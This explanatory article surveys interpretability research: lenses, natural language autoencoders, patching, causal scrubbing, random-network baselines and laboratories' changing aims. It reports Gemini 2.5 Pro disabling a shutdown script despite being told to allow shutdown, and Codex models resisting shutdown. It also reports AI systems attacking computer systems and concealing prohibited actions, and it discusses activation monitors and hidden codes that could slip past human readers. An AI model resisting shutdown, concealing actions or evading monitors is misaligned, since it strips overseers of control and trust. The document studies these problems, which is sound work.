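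If researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, a probe is probably the better tool. Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on specific tasks, but the oracles never beat simple probes. An oracle is more useful when nobody has labelled examples, but somebody still has to think of the question. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, its developers had no reason to ask about the user's first language until they saw descriptions that mentioned it. If they had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle could have answered "yes" based on the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian when no question has suggested it. Researchers can ask an oracle an open-ended question about an activation, but the answers are often too vague to be wrong.

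### Reading words through a lens

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens without needing a question. The older kind, the logit lens, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer:

scores = U × norm(h)

Here norm rescales the activation, and U is the table the model uses at the end to score every token. This works well in late layers, but in earlier layers the model often arranges the same information differently, so the list may be gibberish.

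Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

scores = U × norm(J × h)

J is a table of numbers that translates an activation into the arrangement of the last layer. Each entry records how much one number in the final activation changes, on average, when one number in h rises slightly:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. J therefore includes effects on words that the model might produce much later. Researchers compute one such table for each layer.

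Suppose the final layer represents "legs" as (1, 0) and "spider" as (0, 1), and an activation h halfway through the model is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "legs" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. If the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, then J × h is (1, 3), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

The averaging keeps the lens from just predicting the next word. If the prompt is "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the activation for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". Across unrelated prompts, the same activation mostly makes the model more likely to produce words about spiders.

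A Hugging Face tutorial, *J-Space* (2026), compares the two lenses on an open Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

A word on the list could be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging the strengths of two words' directions in the activation and leaving everything else unchanged. When they swapped "spider" with "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps had to be made at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves,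 which suggests that the model uses the intermediate step to reach the answer.

### What the J-space leaves out

Usually, only about 25 words have directions that are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few such directions can combine to form. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activation's variance, but it has a large effect on some tasks.

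To measure this effect, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to say, so that the removal would not itself stop the model from giving its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that needed an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On maths problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

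In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

Because of these results, the researchers call the J-space a workspace, after global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised systems share a small amount of information through a common channel, while most processing happens outside it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison but dispute how close it is. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they object that the J-space has no dedicated units or self-sustaining loops of activity,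 and that Claude has no body or lasting memory of past events. Their first draft also objected that nobody had shown information entering the J-space all at once or not at all, as it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then tested mixtures of two country names. Early layers represented the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache treat this as progress on that last objection.

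They also doubt that the J-space holds 25 separate ideas, since people can hold only three or four in mind. Several of the words the lens lists may describe one idea. For example, "whale", "ocean" and "swimming" may all reflect a single thought about a shark. Later analysis suggested about six ideas in total. Most of their other objections concern the comparison with the brain and don't affect whether the listed words are right.

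The lens can be useful even when the text doesn't hint at the word it finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared as Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out. The lens also needs little compute, since reading an activation takes one multiplication by a precomputed table.

Its vocabulary, however, consists of single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two words, and other ideas may have no suitable word. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense, and most lists from roughly the first third of the layers are noise.

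The model can do things without using the J-space, which is a more serious gap for safety. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written, but the lens shows no numbers until someone asks for the count. Gurnee and colleagues say that a well-practised harmful behaviour might escape notice in the same way. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so an innocent-looking list is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

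### Describing an activation in sentences

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which helped trace the Russian replies, is not limited to single words. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is ordinary text of up to about 500 tokens.

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation into its prompt in place of a token, and it writes a description. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It sees only the description and has to produce the original activation h. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

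loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA doesn't have to describe how long it was.

Two unmodified copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would need at that point to predict the next words. They then train the verbaliser to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.

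The summaries are only Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases into the descriptions. The descriptions also keep the summaries' style throughout training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns from their scores. Suppose it writes four, and the squared errors of the rebuilt activations are 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.30. The average is 0.27, so training makes the second and third descriptions more likely and the others less likely. The third's likelihood increases most because its error is lowest. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. This stage raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end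 processors.

The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The warm start starts the verbaliser with a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from that style, but the writing still gets worse during training.

Readable text could also contain a hidden code. For example, the order of the bullet points might give the reconstructor information that a person would miss. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. If the NLA had relied on such a code, the FVE should have dropped sharply. It dropped only a little, and the drop didn't grow with training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions lowered the FVE more, but those changes also remove ordinary information. The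 tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, though a code based on which false details the verbaliser mentions might survive translation.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

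The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor then produced one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ, which should represent only the edit, since errors common to both reconstructions cancel out. They added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break:

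h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were barely coherent. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several words or matter more at another layer. The edit may instead have simply made the model more likely to output "mouse", whether or not it had a plan.

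A second experiment makes that explanation less likely as a general account of how such edits work. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the description, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not contain those numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

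### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from an NLA for one of Alibaba's Qwen models correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

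The descriptions were still informative enough that a separate model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The problem may also be smaller than the share of unsupported claims suggests, because a claim about what the model predicts will come next could be correct even if nothing in the text so far supports it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern. For a text about Korean history, one description correctly identified the subject as historical records of the Joseon dynasty, but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions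 mainly for recurring themes. They could test these patterns only on claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstruction loss might be expected to discourage them. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true one raised the error more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. In Lek and colleagues' own NLAs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose.

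One reason, according to Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that the loss rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor identify the activation, even if they are false. The wrong names in the Jonn Hart example may still have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the text contained a person's full name.

The loss can also fail to reward the verbaliser for a true statement. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right, each equally often, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor still has to choose between left and right, which average to zero, so its expected squared error is 2, the same as without the description. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could be either right or up, "horizontal" identifies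 it as right. Their version kept most of the gains in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it didn't eliminate those claims.

Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalised claims it ruled out. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using it only for a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities. But the judge can check only claims that the text confirms or rules out, so this method may not make claims about the model's reasoning any more reliable.

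### The choice of layer and the length of training

An NLA describes activations from the layer its developers chose, but the information they want may be in another layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B. For six secret words, it revealed the word more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer, which it had not been trained on. They got better results on these words by giving the NLA activations from many layers at once.

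The rhyme experiment shows the same sensitivity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Haiku, however, they had trained the NLA on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

Longer training does not always improve the descriptions either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming the technique behind an answer to a maths problem. These details probably did little to help rebuild the activation, so training replaced them with others that helped more.

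The verbaliser has to write hundreds of tokens for each token it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of neighbouring activations instead. This made a secret word harder to find, because the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's reply. Averaging made invented facts easier to find, as long as it covered only the invented passage, because the sign of invention was present throughout that passage.

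Their best evidence that NLAs can add information to the text comes from asking Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore held information that the model couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a team that wanted only these facts could use a stronger model instead.

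The descriptions were less useful for explaining why Qwen had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave it multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether it changed its answer when they removed the hint. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the error. None of their improvements to the NLA raised the judge's score, nor did training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

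## How can an explanation be checked, and how often do explanations fail?

A false explanation of a model can be as clear and detailed as a true one, so researchers check explanations by experiment. They change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They did this in the Dallas example when they replaced Texas with California.

### Removing a component or swapping its activation

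In an ablation, researchers remove a component and see what gets worse. They have to replace its output with something, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the output always lies between 9 and 11, depending on the prompt. Setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value they never normally receive, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the information about the prompt and disturbs little else.

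Activation patching is more precise because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Take "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Researchers run the model on both, then run the first prompt again with one component's activation copied from the second. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the component's score as

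score = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, M is the component's activation and Y is a measure of the output. If the model prefers "are" to "is" by 3 in the normal run and by 0.5 after the swap, the component scores −2.5. It therefore carries some of the information about whether the subject is plural, at least for this pair of prompts.

### A circuit with two paths

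Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applications from people in a poor district. One path through the model uses the applicant's postcode, and another uses the name of the nearest branch. Either path alone is enough to produce a rejection.

| Paths still working | Model's preference for refusing |
|---|---|
| Postcode and branch | 4 |
| Postcode only | 4 |
| Branch only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

An auditor finds the postcode path and offers it as the explanation. Researchers would judge it by three criteria.

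An explanation is faithful if the parts it names can produce the behaviour on their own. With only the postcode path working, the preference is still 4, so the faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues used is (4 − 0) ÷ (4 − 0) = 1, which is perfect.

The explanation is minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary. Its only part is the postcode path, and removing that path reduces the preference to 0, so the explanation passes this test too.

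An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. To test this, the auditor removes the same parts from the explanation and from the full model, and compares the results. Without the postcode path, the explanation predicts a preference of 0, but the model still has the branch path and gives 4, so the explanation fails by the largest possible margin. A bank that had relied on the faithfulness score might delete the postcode path, say it had fixed the problem and keep refusing the same people.

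An explanation that names both paths is faithful and complete, but a careless test of minimality would reject it, because removing either path alone changes nothing and so each looks unnecessary. A proper test checks whether removing a part makes a difference after some of the other parts have been removed. With the branch path already removed, removing the postcode path reduces the preference from 4 to 0, so the postcode path belongs in the explanation.

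To test completeness, an auditor should try every combination of a circuit's parts. But a circuit with 20 parts has more than a million combinations, so in practice researchers try only some of them.

Patching can also mislead here, depending on its direction. If the auditor starts with an applicant from the poor district and copies in the postcode activation from a rich one, the branch path still triggers a refusal and the postcode scores 0. If the auditor starts with the rich applicant and copies in the poor district's postcode activation, the model refuses and the postcode scores 4. If the model needed both clues to refuse, the results would be reversed, so both experiments are worth doing.

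According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), interpretability researchers usually take for granted the counterfactual theory of causation behind such tests and ignore its known pitfalls. The theory, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, holds roughly that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By that standard, neither the postcode nor the branch caused the refusal, since the refusal would have happened without either.

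Real models do have backup paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, cites experiments in which ablating one part of a model had no effect because other parts compensated, which researchers call the hydra effect. An unchanged output after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the ablated component plays no role.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by randomising everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. *Causal Scrubbing*, the paper that introduced the method, tried it on a model that checks whether brackets balance. Brackets balance if they include equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, counting from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

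Suppose someone claims that part A of such a model checks the numbers, part B checks the order, and the other parts are irrelevant. The test would go as follows.

1. Take a string, such as (()), which balances.
2. Pick another string at random for which A should give the same result, such as ))((, which also has equal numbers. Run the model on it and keep A's activation.
3. Do the same for B. The string ((( would do, because its closing brackets never outnumber its opening ones.
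4. For every other part of the model, take the activation from any string at all.
5. Put all these activations into the run on (()), let the model finish, and record its loss, measured against the right answer for (()).
6. Repeat this for many strings and compare the average loss with the model's normal loss.

If the explanation is right, the model should still answer that (()) balances, even though neither ))(( nor ((( does. If A also depends on the order of the brackets, the substituted activation will probably change the answer and raise the loss.

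An explanation can pass this test because it contains very little specific information. If every detail of every part matters under the explanation, the researchers have nothing to swap and the loss can't change. *Causal Scrubbing* therefore suggests starting with a broad claim and gradually making it more specific, while checking how well it still accounts for the model's behaviour.

A wrong explanation can also pass a check. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests of causal scrubbing on artificial computations whose workings the researchers already knew. The method recognised correct explanations and could measure how wrong many incorrect ones were, but some incorrect ones passed because of what the researchers call cancellation.

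Suppose the bracket model also uses the length of the string as a shortcut. The shortcut helps on half the strings and misleads the model on the other half. An explanation that ignores length is wrong, and scrubbing according to that explanation removes the shortcut:

| Strings | Normal loss | Loss after scrubbing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half where the shortcut helps | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Half where it misleads | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
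| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Scrubbing changed the loss on every string, but the average loss is unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Comparing the losses string by string would have exposed the mistake, because the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is 0.4. The changes are most likely to cancel out when the original model makes many errors, because scrubbing can do little to improve a model that is nearly always right.

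The method has other limits. If only one string in the data has a certain property, researchers have nothing to swap it with. They also can't distinguish two accounts of what happens inside a part if both would give the same result for every input. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of two sorting procedures. Both produce the same list, so researchers can't tell them apart if their explanation treats sorting as one step, but they can if it spells out the intermediate steps.

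Researchers could also make changes that should alter the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct, and check that they do. But such changes may put the model in a state it never normally reaches, causing a correct explanation to fail the test.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Nobody knows how often explanations fail overall, partly because researchers mostly publish the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues are an exception, reporting a success rate of about a quarter for their graphs. Researchers can still test a method by applying it to a case where any explanation must be wrong and checking whether it produces one anyway.

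In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested a large number of places without allowing for coincidences. If researchers test 1,000 unrelated measurements at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look significant by chance.

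*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its parameters set at random, so that the network has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 positive or negative sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

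A standard correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with, because a random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so its activations preserve much of the information about which words were in the review. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. In that case the probe has learned this itself, and its accuracy is no evidence that the network represents opinions about films.

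Other studies cited in the paper found the same weakness in most of the field's methods. Maps meant to show which pixels an image model relied on can look sensible even after the model has been randomised. Sparse autoencoders find easily labelled features even in random language models. Searches for circuits, and methods that match a network to a simple algorithm, can also appear to succeed on networks with nothing to find.

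A set of features with sensible labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method might have produced a similar set from noise. This doesn't mean that the features in trained models are imaginary, since it is hard to believe that a swap in a random network would produce the capital of California.

Researchers can check an explanation by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting both results. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model and 75% on the random copy, when guessing would give 50%. Only 10 of the 35 points above chance then depend on anything the model learned. For a statistical test, researchers could repeat the analysis on 99 random copies. If the probe were more accurate on the trained model than on every copy, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 100.

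Researchers can also choose a baseline to suit the question. Randomising a single block of layers would show whether the result depends on that block. A copy from partway through training would show whether the supposed mechanism appeared before the ability it is meant to explain. These baselines are easy for AI researchers to create but mostly impossible for neuroscientists, who can't randomise a brain. The paper still calls passing such a test a low bar, because a method can pass and still pick the wrong explanation.

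### How much a circuit depends on the data

If a circuit is a real feature of a model, two teams studying the same behaviour should find roughly the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this in three small language models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B). They used three standard tasks: working out who received something in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and naming a year later than one in the prompt.

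The researchers varied the data by bootstrapping, or drawing prompts at random from the original set and putting each one back before drawing the next. A new set of the same size repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. They made 100 such sets and searched for a circuit in each. They compared pairs of circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43.

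The circuits were highly unstable. They changed with the sample of prompts and with nearly everything else the researchers varied, including how the second prompt was altered for patching and whether scores were combined by the mean or the median. When the researchers varied several choices at once on the task about years, they found many different circuits in GPT-2 small, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

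Some of this variation comes from the model itself. For one task in GPT-2 small, exact measurements showed that the effect of every connection varied greatly from one prompt to the next. Measuring a large model this way would take too much computing, so most studies estimate the effects with a faster, gradient-based method, which adds its own errors.

Small differences in scores can change which connections are included in a circuit. If researchers keep connections that score above 0.5, a connection that averages 0.51 in one sample and 0.49 in the next will appear only in the first circuit. Averaging can also hide a connection that matters on every prompt. If a connection raises the right answer's score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average is zero and it is left out.

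These are small models and old benchmark tasks, and circuits that share few connections might still give much the same explanation. An organisation that wants only a rough idea of how its model works could accept this variation. One that intends to delete a particular connection, or to assure a regulator that ethnicity plays no part in a decision, would need to know how often the finding holds in a new sample. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report this routinely. It would help to know, for instance, that one connection appeared in 97 of 100 resampled circuits and another in only 40.

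### When several explanations fit

Some disagreements between explanations would remain even with unlimited data. For example, a network might answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. One researcher finds a part that detects "at least one is on" and a part that detects "both are on", and explains the answer as "at least one, but not both". Another researcher finds parts for "only the left one" and "only the right one" in the same network. If each pair of parts can produce every answer by itself, both explanations are perfectly faithful, but neither is complete.

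In this version of the loan example, the two researchers disagree about what the network computes. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the network was random. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available observations can't determine its value. The paper argues that common questions in interpretability have this problem, and that it largely explains the field's unstable results.

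The cause can also lie in the data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "El doctor". Researchers trace the choice to one neuron. If every doctor in their examples is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is guessing gender from profession, which is a bias somebody should fix, whereas if it represents "male", the model is only passing on a gender given in the text.

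Testing "The doctor is a woman" and "The nurse is a man" might settle this, but more examples of the same kind won't. If the neuron is active for the nurse and not for the doctor, the claim that it is biased is probably wrong. The researchers could learn this only because their claim implied something about sentences they hadn't yet tried.

Lee and colleagues want every explanation to make a claim that an experiment could refute, to be reproducible by other researchers, and to predict problems before they occur. They find that many current results fall short of these standards. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and a change that works on one prompt may fail on a very similar one. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

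One successful example comes from medicine. Some models for grading knee arthritis first predict a list of signs that a radiologist would recognise, then calculate the severity from that list. When experts corrected the predicted signs, the severity predictions improved significantly. But such a model depends on doctors labelling the signs in advance, and nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model might do.

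Psychologists faced a similar crisis when many of their published findings failed to replicate. One remedy was preregistration, in which researchers publish their prediction and method of analysis before they collect the data. An interpretability team could do the same by writing down which ablation should change the model's answer, and by how much, before running it. Otherwise, the team can easily keep adjusting its proposed circuit until the results seem to support it.

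*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers stop searching for the one true explanation. They would instead state which questions an explanation should answer, then measure how well it answers them and how uncertain the result is. For the bank, the question could be what happens to refusals when somebody removes the postcode path. The auditor's explanation answers that question wrongly, even if it answers others well.

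### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly trying to get lower reconstruction errors from fewer active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), team members write that this was the wrong measure of progress. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, they explain, but they never knew what a smaller, nonzero error allowed anyone to do.

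The team learned more in 2025 by using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because the classifier would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the SAE classifiers did worse than simple linear probes. A probable reason is that an SAE discards part of each activation and may split one idea among many features, whereas a probe can use the whole activation.

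Later results have mostly been similar. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the prediction about unfamiliar data was largely false, and they report similarly poor results when researchers used SAEs to make models forget things. They mention one study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, but the SAE did worse when all the text was in English. When Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, SAE features did no better than a plain steering direction. The DeepMind team says it would have expected the SAE to help with something so abstract.

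In all these tasks, researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change, and they could usually collect examples of it. SAEs have a better record of finding things nobody had specified. Nanda and colleagues credit them, and the closely related transcoders, with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person, extracting a hidden goal and discovering that models plan ahead. They advise using an SAE to find out what might be there, then building a dataset to study it directly. A company that wants to block requests for malware already knows what it is looking for, so it should probably train a probe.

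### Why two laboratories changed their aims

The disappointing results with SAEs contributed to a larger change. In December 2025, DeepMind's team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. Nanda, who leads the team, gives several reasons in the announcement's summary. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had made less progress than the team had hoped. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting in complicated environments and reasoning at length.

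The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says more bluntly that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". The announcement, however, doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with enough time. The team's impression is that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nearly all the successes so far concern the legible structure.

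The team now tests its ideas on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for an aim nobody can test yet. For example, the team might try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predict which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. It starts with the simplest method and uses complicated ones only if that fails. It tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

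One of its examples involved no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer and had been told that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They had correctly predicted the effect of a change, which is a better test than many circuits have passed. The same explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

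Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey, who had led the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes it in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a post on the interpretability team's site. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

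Lindsey's first reasons are about urgent needs more than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra raises the same concern, so developers need monitors that read activations. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal prohibited actions, and investigators want to know what a model represented internally when it acted.

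DeepMind advises trying simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought. That was enough to solve the shutdown puzzle because Gemini had written down the conflict between its instructions. If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will more often have to start with harder methods.

### The case for the older aim

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind, argues that a field can't pursue understanding and practical results side by side, because practical results will take priority. It says interpretability methods require more resources than methods that look only at inputs and outputs, yet both are judged on the same performance in practical tasks. Only interpretability work that outperforms the simpler methods will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand how the model works. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders fail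 to provide either understanding or practical results, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to planning research around its expected uses, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially on a deadline. Others reply that most progress comes in small steps, and that reducing a risk doesn't require a deep theory of intelligence. Nanda and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They accept that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and want some of the field to continue with it, though they say their own team disagrees about how much. But they think such work is over-supplied because researchers enjoy it.

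A different argument probably matters more to an organisation that has to manage a model's risks. testingthewaters cites the hope, expressed in an early paper on language model circuits, that reverse-engineering would reveal problems nobody had noticed and even anticipate those of models not yet built. A proxy task can't fully replace that, because somebody has to think of the problem before designing the task. A team that measures itself by how well it detects malware requests will get better at detecting them, but won't necessarily find problems it hasn't thought of. DeepMind's interest in hidden goals partly addresses this limitation, since the investigators don't know the goal in advance, but they do know that there is one to find.

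Cammarata's work on neurons gives new evidence for the older aim. In his account, researchers stopped studying networks directly because they believed the networks were tangled, and then spent years building second networks to untangle them. The early figures were discouraging. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project he started at OpenAI, also in 2023, could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

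His recent estimate of about 90% came from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence of a rise. But if he is even roughly right, DeepMind's disappointment may have had more to do with SAEs than with the networks. He proposes having AI agents run far more experiments on neurons and circuits than people could. Those experiments will need the same controls as any others. If neurons are the right parts to study, circuits built from them should mostly hold up on a new sample of prompts, and the agents should find much less to explain in a network with random parameters.

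## How much of a model is left unexplained, and how is the rest located?

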